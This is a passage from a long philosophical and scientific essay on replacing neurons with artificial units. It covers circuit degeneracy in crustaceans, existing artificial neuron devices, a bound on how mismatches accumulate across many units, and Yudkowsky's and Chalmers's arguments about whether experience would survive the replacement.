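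About four million of the circuits, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. They kept a circuit only if every feature was within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, 2.2 per cent of the total.

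These circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength the researchers had tried. The seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in living animals. In one pair of circuits with very similar bursts, every conductance Prinz and colleagues compared differed by at least a factor of three. Even when they kept only circuits within 10 per cent of a chosen example on all 15 features, most of the synapses still varied over the whole range.

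More recent modelling points to the same conclusion. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits whose bursts all start and end in the same order, even though seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range across the set.

It is less clear how far real animals use this freedom. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to challenge the conclusion that nature builds its circuits with such disparate parameters. A database of models can show only which circuits would work. Prinz and colleagues, however, cite measurements of the same identifiable neuron in different animals, in which the density of particular membrane currents varied severalfold. The possibility alone is a problem for anyone testing a replacement unit,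 because two circuits can agree on 15 careful measurements and be built very differently, and a tester who had only the recordings would not know.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls this variability "cryptic". Unlike the switch in Unit C, many of these differences can be revealed by perturbing the circuits. For instance, injecting current into a network of oscillators shifts the timing of its rhythm, and the size of the shift indicates how strongly the neurons are connected.

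A circuit may tolerate one perturbation but not another, as *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* notes in its work on a 31-parameter model of the crab's pyloric circuit. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* took 100 models with different parameters but similar output, and tested each by changing its parameters further. The rhythm withstood changes to the connections between neurons better than changes to the neurons themselves. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for replacement, because a new unit is a change to the neuron.

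Temperature is an especially demanding test because it affects every process in the tissue at once, and by different amounts. Tang and colleagues (2012) tested crab ganglia in *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes*. Between 7 and 23°C, the relative timing of the bursts hardly changed. Beyond that range, the timing varied more from one animal to the next, and the rhythm eventually broke down, though it recovered on cooling. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) varied the pH from 5.5 to 10.4. The crab's rhythms generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8, but their sensitivity varied greatly between animals. Circuits that had looked alike under ordinary conditions behaved differently under extreme ones, probably because their conductances had been different all along.

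A test of a replacement unit therefore has to include perturbations, such as warming and cooling the unit, changing the acidity around it, applying drugs, and cutting off some of its usual inputs. These are still tests of interface equivalence, since heat and acid reach a neuron through its surroundings and so count as inputs. Some of these conditions are also common. A brain has to get through fevers and anaesthetics, and a unit that matched its neuron only at 37°C would stop matching it during a fever.

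Perturbations narrow the possibilities but leave more than one. Many of the model pyloric circuits fail under simulated doses of dopamine, or of a drug that blocks potassium channels, but the circuits that still perform correctly differ widely in some of their parameters. Each new kind of test rules out some of the remaining Unit Bs, but any Unit C will pass them all.

### What engineers have built

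No existing device comes close to handling every channel listed for a neuron. Each simulation or device built so far matches a small part of what a neuron does, and researchers have judged them by quite different standards.

The most thorough match is between two pieces of software. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes work that Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published in 2021. They trained deep neural networks, which are layered computer models, to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. The simulation includes the cell's branching shape, the electrical behaviour of its membrane and many synapses. Given the incoming spikes, a network had to predict the simulated cell's voltage and its outgoing spikes to the millisecond, which took five to eight layers.

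Much of that complexity came from one type of molecule, the NMDA receptor. It passes current in response to a transmitter only if the membrane around it is already partly active, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch can have more effect than the same inputs spread out. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to match it.

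They first tried the method on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The results show why such testing works and what it relies on. The neuron had 100 synapses, and the network was told whether each one had received input in each of the last 80 milliseconds. That makes 8,000 yes-or-no entries and more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible histories. The training data covered only two hours, or 7.2 million milliseconds, yet a network with one hidden unit predicted the spikes almost perfectly. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it would rate a spike as more likely in the first 99.7 per cent of the time.

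A network can learn so much from so little data because the model neuron behaves regularly. An input's influence fades smoothly with time, and similar input histories have similar effects. A lapse like Unit B's would break that pattern, and two hours of random input would almost certainly not reveal it. The larger network for the pyramidal cell performed well on inputs very unlike those in its training, which is better evidence than a high score on similar inputs. That evidence still depends on the cell having no rare, unexpected behavior.

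The networks matched a simulated neuron, not a living one, so any mistake in the simulation would reappear in the copy. They take spikes arriving at synapses as input and produce voltage and spikes as output. They leave out nitric oxide, electric fields, and interactions with glia and the blood supply. Once trained, they also don't change with experience as a neuron's synapses do.

In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) used living neurons as the standard for the silicon hippocampal and respiratory neurons that Discover described. They wrote equations describing the chips' circuits. Then they injected a varying current into a rat neuron, recorded its voltage for about a second, and used a computer to search for settings that made the equations match the recording. Keeping those settings fixed, they checked how well the equations predicted the neuron's response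 to the 60 test currents, each ten seconds long.

The predictions matched the recorded voltage with 94–97 per cent accuracy, defined as one minus the typical error as a fraction of the full height of the voltage swings. A neuron spends most of its time between spikes, so a model can score well by predicting the quiet stretches correctly, even if it misses spikes. A model that matched the voltage perfectly except for missing five spikes every second, each a full-height pulse lasting one millisecond, would still score about 93 per cent.

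Abu-Hassan and colleagues also report how often the predicted and actual spikes coincided, corrected for chance. In the examples they give, the scores were 29 and 43 per cent for the hippocampal neuron and 56 and 71 per cent for the respiratory one. These scores are more relevant because a neuron's neighbours respond to its spikes when they actually occur, and they are far from a match. Some of the shortfall may come from variability in the neuron itself, since the researchers note that random fluctuations shift the timing of its spikes, so that its responses to steady current are not reproducible. How much of the shortfall this explains depends on how closely the neuron's own spikes would coincide if the same current were applied twice.

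The largest errors for the respiratory neuron came when the current pushed its voltage lower than it had during fitting. As with the crustacean circuits, though on a smaller scale, a match within the familiar range gave less assurance outside it. The stimulation also included chaotic currents, which make a neuron's state depend less on what happened earlier. That helps in finding the right settings, but a tester trying to expose something like Unit B would want currents that make the state depend more on what happened earlier.

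The comparison was electrical and left out most of the ways signals normally reach a neuron. Abu-Hassan and colleagues injected current directly into the cell body and used drugs to block the synapses. They omitted the active electrical behaviour of the dendrites, which they suggest a second compartment could add. They also compared the living cells with the equations running on a computer, having checked separately that the equations describe a simpler chip with three types of ion channel. This procedure is reasonable, but no chip took the neuron's place in the tissue.

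An experiment on lobster neurons came closer to that two decades earlier. *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szücs et al., 2000) describes an electronic neuron that reproduced the irregular bursts of cells in the pyloric circuit. The researchers connected it to living cells through an adjustable artificial synapse, so that the electronic neuron and its neighbours affected each other. When the living cells had lost their normal rhythm, adding the electronic neuron restored it.

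This is the closest any of the work comes to the first step of Chalmers's story, because a working part sat among living neurons and exchanged signals with them. But the exchange was purely electrical and went through electrodes. Success was also judged by rhythm. Prinz and colleagues found that hundreds of thousands of different model circuits can produce a normal pyloric rhythm, so a restored rhythm is weak evidence that the new part does everything the old one did.

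Later researchers have used the same kind of hybrid to study the living neurons. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) paired the same simulated neuron with living neurons of four types from the stomatogastric ganglion. They used dynamic clamp, in which a computer reads a neuron's voltage through an electrode, calculates the current that a synapse would produce and injects it. They wanted to see whether adjusting the connections could make up for differences between the neurons. To the extent that it can, a circuit may go on working with an imperfect substitute. That would help a patient, but it would also make the imperfection harder to detect in a test.

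Most of the devices from 2025 and 2026 use memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*, made theirs from clusters of silver atoms between two platinum electrodes. The clusters drift, and a conducting thread repeatedly forms and breaks. Their movement is partly random, so the device's spikes are irregular, like those in the brain.

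The team compared the irregularity of the memristor circuit's spikes with recordings from three areas of the monkey cortex, using two measures. One is the standard deviation of the gaps between spikes divided by the average gap, which is 0 for evenly spaced spikes and about 1 for spikes at completely random times. The other is how much each gap differs from the next. By changing the voltage and the components around the memristor, the team could match the values of all the neurons they plotted from a visual area and a premotor area, and about 70 per cent of those from an area that plans reaching movements.

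Midya and colleagues show that one device can reproduce the firing statistics of several types of neuron. This is a much weaker requirement than interface equivalence, because two neurons can be equally irregular and never fire at the same moment. The devices also ran on roughly 0.6 to 3 volts, whereas a neuron's spike is about a tenth of a volt, and the team did not connect them to living tissue.

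In 2025, engineers at UMass Amherst announced an artificial neuron that operates at 0.1 volts, a tenth of what earlier versions needed. It uses tiny protein wires from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*. *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a memristor that the same group had already made with these wires. Signals close in size to those of living neurons should make it possible to connect a device to living cells without an amplifier. The match is only electrical, and mostly in amplitude.

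In 2026, Northwestern University's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* reported a test on real brain tissue. Engineers there printed artificial neurons on flexible plastic using inks containing flakes of graphene and molybdenum disulfide. Earlier devices spiked too slowly when made from organic materials and too fast when made from metal oxides. The printed neurons produced spikes of about the right shape and duration, either singly, continuously or in bursts. These signals reliably set off activity in living neurons when the team applied them to slices of mouse cerebellum.

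The neurons in the slice responded to the printed device's spikes much as they would to natural ones, which is direct evidence of a match on one channel in one direction. A replacement unit would also have to respond to signals from the tissue. It would have to release neurotransmitter, because synapses do not normally pass voltage spikes to the next cell, and handle everything else on the list, from nitric oxide to the demand for blood.

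Duration is another problem. In the Live Science article *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, Timothée Levi, who works on artificial neurons at the University of Bordeaux and was not involved in the Northwestern study, said that such devices are still far from communicating fully with living neurons. He said researchers can achieve this communication for a short time, but not for a long one. Abu-Hassan and colleagues used patterns of current that totaled ten minutes for each neuron, while some of the changes that a replacement unit must reproduce take days.

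## From a matched unit to a matched brain

If a unit is equivalent to its neuron, the rest of the brain should carry on as before. There is a short proof of this, though the result isn't obvious, because a brain is full of loops and a neuron's output may come back to it a moment later in altered form.

We can divide time into steps shorter than the quickest effect one cell can have on another. Two copies of a brain start in the same state and receive the same sensory input, but one has the original neuron and the other has the unit. If anything outside the unit ever differed between the copies, there would be a first step at which it did. Until then, the unit would have received exactly what the neuron received, and so responded in the same way. The cells around it would have had the same history, signals and sensory input as their counterparts, so they could not differ at that step. Therefore,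 nothing outside the unit ever differs between the copies. This holds even if the unit's output loops back to it, because a change would have to leave the unit before it could return.

A brain with one unit in it behaves just like the original, so surgeons can replace the next neuron as if they were working on the original. The second neuron's surroundings now contain a unit, but nothing that reaches the neuron has changed. The surgeons can repeat this for any number of neurons, in any order. If every match is exact, the last replacement changes the brain's behavior no more than the first did.

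The proof requires that exactness, and also that the parts affect one another only through the channels on the engineers' list. A real brain full of chips would probably meet neither condition.

### A channel missing from the list

Suppose engineers test a chip in a bath of fluid at 37°C and find that its signals match its neuron's perfectly. The chip gives off slightly more heat than the neuron did, but the bath carries it away. When surgeons implant one chip, the blood does the same. When they implant a billion side by side, the chips warm one another and soon reach a temperature at which nobody has tested them. The engineers left heat off the list of outputs, so the chips were never equivalent to neurons, but testing one chip's signals in a bath could not have revealed this.

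In the LessWrong post *Is the mind a program?* (2024), Euan McLean uses the term "causal closure" for the property that the proof needs. A description of the brain is causally closed if the state it gives for one moment, plus outside input, is enough to predict the state it gives for the next. A list of which neurons are firing would be closed if nothing else affected which neurons fire next. McLean argues that the list isn't closed, and that adding the missing details doesn't easily fix this. McLean counts four ways that fluctuations in ATP alone could affect firing, and the movement of ATP depends on electric fields, ion channels and small differences in temperature. McLean's argument is about computer simulations of a whole brain, but a unit built from an incomplete description would have the same fault.

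Readers of *Is the mind a program?* replied that nothing interesting is perfectly closed. One reader's laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour but that no abstract model of a laptop would include. Another argued that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, or change a few isolated spikes without changing what the brain computes. McLean accepted that closure comes in degrees and that the case for each mechanism is tenuous by itself, but thought that with so many candidates, at least one was quite likely to matter. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much difference an omission would make. To answer that, the proponent of replacement needs a way to measure the mismatch between a unit and its neuron.

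### Noisy neurons

Neurons are noisy, so even the same brain, restarted from the same state with the same input, would not behave in exactly the same way. The fair requirement is therefore that, for every sequence of inputs, the unit gives each possible response with the same probability as the neuron does.

The proof still works with probabilities in place of responses, as long as the chance events inside one unit are independent of those inside the others. Engineers could easily violate this condition. Suppose a thousand neurons each fire at random about once a second, and a thousand chips do the same but all use the same random numbers from a shared generator. Each chip matches its neuron's statistics perfectly, but the chips all fire in unison about once a second, which the neurons would almost never do. The generator links the chips through a channel that the neurons didn't have.

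People also disagree about whether a neuron's noise is part of what it computes. In a comment on *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, another of McLean's posts, a critic compared thermal noise in the brain to the random numbers in a Markov chain Monte Carlo calculation, which finds an answer by repeated random sampling. If the true answer is 8.00, one stream of random numbers might give 7.98 and another 8.01, each with an uncertainty of 0.03. Reproducing a particular run would require the same random numbers. If those came from an instrument that measured the wind, reproducing them would mean simulating the atmosphere, even though the wind is not part of the calculation. The critic thought that simulating the jiggling atoms in someone's brain would likewise be necessary to reproduce their exact train of thought, but not to capture how they think.

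McLean agreed about random noise but worried that small-scale details might affect the brain systematically. If the temperature varies between 38 and 39°C across the brain, a simulation might do well enough with random variation of the right size, or it might fail unless it included the actual pattern of warm and cool spots. McLean had also suggested that averaging the fluctuations would be enough if they were only noise. The critic replied that a sampling calculation goes badly wrong if every random number between 0 and 1 is replaced with 0.5, and McLean accepted the counterexample.

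A replacement chip therefore can't always give the neuron's average response, because the rest of the brain may rely on the noise around that average. A chip with its own noise, of the right size and kind, would be enough unless the neuron's fluctuations are correlated with something elsewhere in the brain. Correlated fluctuations can carry information, so engineers would have to add them to the list of channels.

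### How small mismatches add up

No real unit will have exactly the right probabilities. Cryptographers measure this kind of mismatch by imagining a tester who is given one of two systems without being told which. The tester can send any inputs, choosing each based on the responses so far, and then guesses which system it is. The tester's advantage is the probability of guessing "chip" when it is the chip, minus the probability of guessing "chip" when it is the neuron. For the neuron that fails to fire once in a hundred trials and the chip that fails twice, a tester who has one trial and guesses "chip" only after a failure has an advantage of 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.

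Let ε be the largest advantage any tester could achieve in telling the chip from the neuron over the whole period of interest, say a day. Lanzenberger and Maurer prove in *Coupling of Random Systems* that two such systems can be understood as equal with probability 1 − ε. We can imagine settling all the chance events before the day begins so that, on all but a fraction ε of days, the chip and the neuron respond alike to every possible input. Like any test from outside, this measure does not capture micro-level differences.

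Now suppose surgeons replace *n* neurons. Let p₀ be the probability that the original brain does some particular thing during the day, such as complaining of a headache, and let pᵢ be the same probability after *i* replacements. Then

pₙ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁),

because all the terms in between cancel. Each bracket compares two brains that differ in a single unit. The rest of the brain, together with anyone listening for the complaint, amounts to a tester of that unit, since inputs go to the unit, responses come back, and the day ends with a yes or a no. So no bracket can be larger than ε, and the total cannot be larger than nε. This is a hybrid argument, named after the part-old, part-new systems in the middle of the series. The blog post *hybrid argument* (2016) explains that the method breaks a difference of *n* steps into *n* differences of one step each.

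A brain may amplify a small difference, so that one misplaced spike leads to a different sentence. The bound already covers this case, because ε is the advantage of the best possible tester, and no brain can exceed it.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. An ε of 0.01 ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, is enough to keep the total within 1 per cent. If a person with the original brain had a 70 per cent chance of complaining of a headache, the chance with the replaced brain would be between 69 and 71 per cent. The same limit applies to anything else the person might do or report that day.

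Nobody could confirm such a close match by testing. Even if the only possible mismatch were an unmistakable failure that neurons never show, testers would need about 26 trillion day-long trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that ε was small enough. With a million units on test at once, that would take about 70,000 years. Engineers would instead have to derive ε from their understanding of the chip and the neuron.

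An ε of 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ is small enough even in the worst case, but a much larger ε may also be enough. Kontorovich (2024) shows in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that if *n* independent parts each have a small mismatch of ε, the mismatch of the whole is at most nε but may be as small as √n × ε, up to a constant factor. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) derive both limits from a more general formula in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, and note that each can be reached even when all the parts are alike. For 86 billion parts, √n is about 293,000, so at the lower limit an ε of around 3 × 10⁻⁸ would keep the total mismatch near 1 per cent.

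Which limit is closer to the truth depends on the kind of mismatch. Suppose 10,000 devices never fail, and each of their substitutes fails with a probability of one in a million. The chance of at least one failure among the substitutes is almost exactly 1 per cent, the sum of the individual mismatches. If instead the originals are fair coins and the substitutes come up heads 50.1 per cent of the time, the sum of 10,000 mismatches of 0.001 is 10, which is useless as a limit on a probability. A tester who tossed each coin once and counted the heads would have an advantage of only about 8 per cent, because 10 extra heads are hard to notice when the total typically varies by about 50.

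A slight error within existing noise therefore adds much less to the detectable difference than a new kind of failure does, even a very rare one. The formulas for independent parts apply only roughly to a brain, because neurons influence one another. They also assume a tester who observes every part, whereas a friend listening to the patient talk observes far less.

### Which differences are too small to count

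A limit of 1 per cent is arbitrary, and so is any smaller one. But the limit can't be zero, because nearly everything that happens near a brain affects it in some way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, discusses this problem in *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*.

A philosophical zombie is an atom-for-atom copy of a person that has no consciousness. Yudkowsky rejects zombies because he thinks consciousness, whatever else it may be, is one of the causes of people's talk about being conscious. Such a copy would have all the same causes, so it couldn't lack consciousness. He doesn't define consciousness as whatever produces such talk, and he allows that a chatbot might talk this way without being conscious. But anyone who thinks consciousness has no physical effects will reject his premise that it helps cause the talk.

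If someone across the room said that flipping a switch would end your consciousness without affecting your brain, Yudkowsky thinks you could dismiss the threat, since you would go on talking about consciousness for the same reasons as before. But the switch does affect your brain, because its gravity pulls on you. If it weighs one gram and is ten metres away, the acceleration is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared. Flipping it changes the pull by much less than that, since the switch hardly moves. Even so, a principle that covered only changes with no detectable effect on you would not cover the switch.

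Yudkowsky therefore compares the pull with heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the molecules in a brain jostle one another, and the switch disturbs them far less than the jostling does. Anyone who doesn't expect the jostling to interrupt their consciousness shouldn't expect the switch to end it. This reasoning works whether consciousness depends on whole cells, on transmitters or on the microtubules inside cells. Yudkowsky thinks even a substance dualist, who believes the mind is not physical, should accept it, since heat evidently doesn't disturb that mind either.

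Yudkowsky accepts that the pull could bring a calcium ion to a channel slightly early and cause an extra spike, which could lead, through an extraordinary series of accidents, to a fatal seizure. Enough tiny pulls together would tear a body apart. The generalized principle is therefore about what is reasonable to expect. If you can't see how a change would alter your inner narrative, and the causes of that narrative are much the same as before, you shouldn't expect the change to end your consciousness.

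A difference can also be easy to detect and still not matter. McLean's critic imagined a chance connection in the brain between the concepts "banana" and "Red Army". Every five years or so, it brings the Red Army to mind a few seconds after a thought about bananas. Removing it would change what the person thinks on some future afternoon, and someone who watched for long enough could detect the change, but the critic thought it obvious that the person would still be the same person. A replaced brain could likewise exceed the 1 per cent limit because of differences nobody would care about.

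### When the cause is exchanged

Yudkowsky ends the essay with a dialogue about neuron replacement. Albert proposes to replace all the neurons in someone's head with tiny robots that have the same connections, the same local input-output behaviour, and analogous internal states and learning rules. Each robot surrounds a neuron, learns to duplicate it and takes over between one spike and the next. The effect on the person's behaviour is much smaller than the effect of heat. (The physicist Roger Penrose appears briefly to object that nothing can duplicate a neuron without using quantum gravity, and then wanders away.)

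Bernice thinks the operation would kill her and the robots would make her body talk about consciousness with nobody there. She says this differs from the zombie story because "I can experimentally detect the difference between neurons and robots." Albert answers that she can also detect the flipping of a switch. He thinks the robots, like the switch, leave the true cause of her talk undisturbed. As proof, he says she will talk in just the same way afterwards.

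Charles objects that the operation did disturb the cause, by replacing it with a different one, the robots. He accepts that the person with the robot brain would be conscious and denies only that this person would be him. But Bernice could make the same objection without accepting that the person would be conscious.

The objection is a good one. The switch leaves every neuron in place and disturbs it less than heat does. The robots also disturb the rest of the brain less than heat does, but only because they do the work of neurons that are no longer there. Albert's comparison with heat covers the change at the interface but not the much larger change inside it, where every neuron has been replaced.

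If someone replaces a pendulum clock's mechanism with a quartz one, the hands keep moving, but the pendulum that helped move them is gone. Similarly, Bernice can agree that consciousness is one of the causes of her talk about it, and that the talk will continue, but still deny that the consciousness will continue. To rule this out, Albert needs to add that consciousness belongs to whatever the robots have in common with the neurons, which is very close to organizational invariance, the claim in dispute.

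Yudkowsky's sequel, *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), makes Albert's position harder to defend. Yudkowsky argues that if you trace talk about consciousness back to its source, you generally find consciousness somewhere, though not necessarily in the thing talking. A mobile phone can produce a speech about inner experience because a conscious person is at the other end of the line. The robots learned their behaviour by scanning Bernice's neurons, so their talk also leads back to a conscious person, Bernice before the operation. This version of the principle would hold even if the robots had no experience.

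Yudkowsky nonetheless sides with Albert and leaves the reasons for later essays. Part of Albert's case assumes that Bernice would notice if her consciousness changed, which depends on how reliable introspection is. The rest may depend on the robots' internal states and learning rules. Robots that resemble neurons internally are more than interface equivalent, and if they produce Bernice's talk in much the same way as her neurons did, it is more natural to say that the cause of that talk is still there. It remains unclear how closely the robots must resemble neurons, because Bernice can always ask for a finer-grained match.

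A 2024 LessWrong argument is meant to work without any such resemblance. Its conclusion is substrate independence, the view that consciousness doesn't require any particular material. It begins with a person who is certainly conscious and says, "Wow, it feels so strange to see and to think." It can't be a constant coincidence that what people say matches what they feel, so the feeling must influence the remark. But a pattern of neural firing produces the remark, and artificial units that fired in the same pattern would produce it too. The feeling must therefore arise from the pattern, whatever the units are made of.

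One commenter called this circular because it assumes that a person with artificial units would say the same things. The person who posted the argument replied that this was only a fact about outward behaviour and followed from deterministic physics. That reply is fair as long as matching units are possible, since matching parts produce matching behaviour. Another commenter questioned whether they are possible, noting that a plank of a different material burns differently. Any chip will differ from a neuron in some way, so the argument depends on these differences fading out instead of spreading. The two eventually agreed, more or less, that the differences would fade out if the chips fired at the same times as the neurons and affected the electromagnetic field in the same way.

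The charge of circularity is stronger against the last step, the inference that the feeling must be the firing pattern because nothing else drives behaviour. In an ordinary brain, living neurons produce that pattern. If the feeling belonged to the neurons' chemistry, it could influence the remark by helping to produce the pattern, and chips could still produce the same pattern and remark without the feeling. Anyone who rules this out has already assumed that the substrate doesn't matter.

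## From matched reports to matched experience

To avoid assuming what is in dispute, Chalmers starts from his opponents' position. He supposes that a brain made entirely of chips has no experience, and asks what the patient's experience would have been like partway through the operation. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't need the premise that experience causes people's talk about it. He calls this the fading qualia argument, and it runs as follows:

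1. The original brain has rich experience, and the fully replaced brain has none. (This is the supposition that Chalmers wants to refute.)
2. A series of brains connects the two. Each has one more chip than the last, and all have the same functional organization.
3. Along the series, experience either stops all at once or fades.
4. It doesn't stop all at once.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything they experience.
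6. Conscious, rational people are never that wrong about their own experience.
7. The supposition is therefore false, and the fully replaced brain has experience.

Chalmers defends steps 4 and 6 only as much more plausible than their denials.

### Stopping all at once

If experience stopped all at once, then replacing one neuron out of 86 billion would end it. A surgeon who swapped that neuron and its chip back and forth could turn all of the person's experience on and off. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, and thinks any stopping point, whether at 50 per cent or 25 per cent, would be arbitrary. The surgeon could also replace the neuron a little at a time, until exchanging a few molecules made the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing.

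In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the argument as a whole but accepts this part of it. He adds that a change to a single neuron rarely has dramatic effects unless it cascades into larger changes. A perfectly matched chip can't start such a cascade, because nothing outside it behaves differently.

Some quantities do change very steeply, and experience might be one of them. Let *x* be the fraction of neurons replaced, and suppose that the intensity of experience is

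1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(x − ½))).

If *k* is large, the intensity drops from nearly full to nearly zero within a narrow stretch around the halfway point, but it still passes through every value in between, so the experience still fades. Chalmers says that all known fundamental laws are continuous in this way, and that continuous laws can't combine to produce a true jump. A sudden stop would therefore need a brute discontinuity in nature.

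The stretch could be very narrow. With *k* at about 800 billion, the fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent would take place during the replacement of a single neuron, and no patient with a whole number of chips would have faded experience. Chalmers would then need the finer series, in which a neuron is part cell and part silicon and still does its job. That is a further demand on engineers who already have trouble with whole neurons, though he would say again that technical obstacles don't bear on the principle. (Whether experience has to fade or stop at any definite point is a separate question, which turns on vagueness and on whether experience depends on the brain as a whole.)

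### Joe at the basketball game

Chalmers calls the patient in the middle of the series Joe. At the basketball game, the red uniforms look a faded pink to him, and shades that used to look different look the same. The crowd sounds like a distant rumble, and the throbbing headache feels like barely a twinge.

Because Joe's functional organization hasn't changed, he still exclaims at how vivid the uniforms are, describes several subtly different reds, and may complain about the noise. If judgment depends only on how a system functions, he also sincerely judges that his experience is as he describes it. He is wrong about almost all of it and can't correct himself.

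Schwitzgebel thinks pink is a poor illustration of fading, because experiencing pink is different from experiencing red but no less of an experience. He doesn't press the objection, since he thinks it is hard or impossible to imagine experience that is only barely there. The argument doesn't depend on the illustration, because it requires only a large gap between the experience Joe claims to have and the experience he has.

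Experience fades in ordinary life too, as when someone falls asleep, and a dog's experience of colour is presumably poorer than a person's. Chalmers points out that in both cases function declines along with experience. A drowsy person doesn't go on believing that they are wide awake, and a dog is worse at telling colours apart. Joe, however, can still sort wavelengths of light as finely as ever.

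A reader of one of Schwitzgebel's posts suggested a closer parallel. Someone who keeps answering "yes" when asked whether they are conscious of a red patch may attend to it less and less, until the answer is mechanical and false. This is a believable case of a report continuing after the experience has stopped. It is still not a full parallel to Joe's case, because attention is part of how a person functions, and a tester could detect that it had drifted.

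Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the fully replaced brain has some experience. Suppose the operation gradually turned red experiences into blue ones. A patient halfway through would still have vivid experiences where they claimed to, and see differences where they claimed to see them. The patient wouldn't be wildly wrong about anything, so step 6 doesn't rule out this case. Chalmers uses a different thought experiment, with a switch between a neural circuit and its substitute, to argue that the experiences would also be of the same kind.

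### What Joe's reports can show

Asking Joe about his experience would not settle the matter. The thought experiment stipulates that the chips match the neurons, so he will say what he would have said without them, whether his experience has survived or faded.

Let S be the hypothesis that his experience has survived, F the hypothesis that it has faded, and R his report that the uniforms look bright red. By Bayes's theorem,

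P(S | R) ÷ P(F | R) = [P(S) ÷ P(F)] × [P(R | S) ÷ P(R | F)].

The last bracket measures how strongly the report favours one hypothesis over the other. After ordinary eye surgery, a patient might have a 90 per cent chance of reporting clearer vision if the operation worked and a 10 per cent chance if it failed. The bracket is then 9, and the report is good evidence that the operation worked. In Joe's case the two probabilities are equal by stipulation, so the bracket is 1. Someone who thought before the operation that Joe's experience had a one in five chance of surviving should still think so afterwards, however many enthusiastic interviews Joe gives.

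Chalmers argues that if Joe's experience weren't vivid, Joe would be mistaken on a scale that we have good reason to think doesn't occur in rational, conscious beings. He doesn't treat Joe's report of vivid experience as proof of it. The argument therefore depends entirely on step 6, and the evidence for that step has to come from somewhere other than Joe.

### A trapped mind

An opponent can try to avoid step 6. If Joe's words would be the same whatever he experienced, perhaps he knows that his experience is fading but can't say so. Searle describes a patient in this situation, who wants to cry out about going blind but hears their own voice report a red object. The patient's beliefs are true but no longer control their behaviour.

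Chalmers replies that there is no room in the system for the new beliefs. The patient is supposed to have acquired the belief that they can't see, the desire to cry out, and a feeling of amazement. Unless minds are independent of brains, some process must underlie these states. The remaining neurons can't be responsible, because they receive the same signals as before and still help support thoughts like "Nice basketball game". Searle can't hold the chips responsible either, because his worry was that chips might not support a mind at all. Chalmers says that if changing the material could turn "pretty colors!" into "Alas!", the rule connecting brains to beliefs would be completely arbitrary.

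This is a good reply. A biological theory can explain why a change of material might take something away from the mind, but in Searle's story the change also adds horror. Only a strong dualist, who thinks that beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works, can easily explain that addition.

However, the reply leaves open the possibility that Joe loses beliefs instead of gaining them. Pylyshyn had already pointed out that, on Searle's view, a patient whose neurons had been replaced by chips would keep talking but stop meaning anything by it. If Joe's remarks about the uniforms no longer express judgments, he isn't massively mistaken, just as someone who talks in their sleep isn't lying. Chalmers says that Joe judges his experience to be vivid "on a functional construal of judgment", which Searle wouldn't accept. But Joe's thoughts about his own experience would then have to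 lack meaning even though he is still conscious, follows the game and converses sensibly. That is strange in a different way from massive error, and step 6 gives no argument against it.

### People who don't know they are blind

If Joe does believe what he says, the question is whether anyone could be so wrong about their own experience. People with Anton syndrome appear to be. They are blind but deny it, usually after damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain. They may describe a room they can't see, and blame poor lighting when they walk into furniture. They seem to believe they are having visual experiences, but they probably have none.

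Chalmers accepts the cases but says they differ from Joe's. These patients' mechanisms for forming beliefs are damaged, and with such damage "anything goes", so they might equally believe they are Napoleon. Joe doesn't confabulate, draws sensible inferences, and has no psychiatric disorder. Step 6 therefore has to be about rational beings whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired, and Anton syndrome is not a counterexample to that.

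But this depends heavily on the word "unimpaired". Chalmers counts Joe as unimpaired because Joe's functional organization has not changed. Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question. On a biological theory, Joe has lost much of the living tissue that his experience depended on, and that is a serious impairment whether or not it affects his behaviour. As Schwitzgebel quotes him, Block holds that Joe's pathology is "one of the conditions that makes introspection unreliable". Allowing only a change in function to count as a pathology assumes that only function matters.

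Chalmers could answer that Joe is at least rational, since he draws the conclusions his evidence supports, but that depends on what his evidence is. If it is the set of signals reaching the parts of his brain that form judgments, he responds to it rationally. If his evidence about his experience is the experience itself, he doesn't, because he experiences faded pink and concludes that he is experiencing bright red. Someone with a biological theory is free to prefer the second account.

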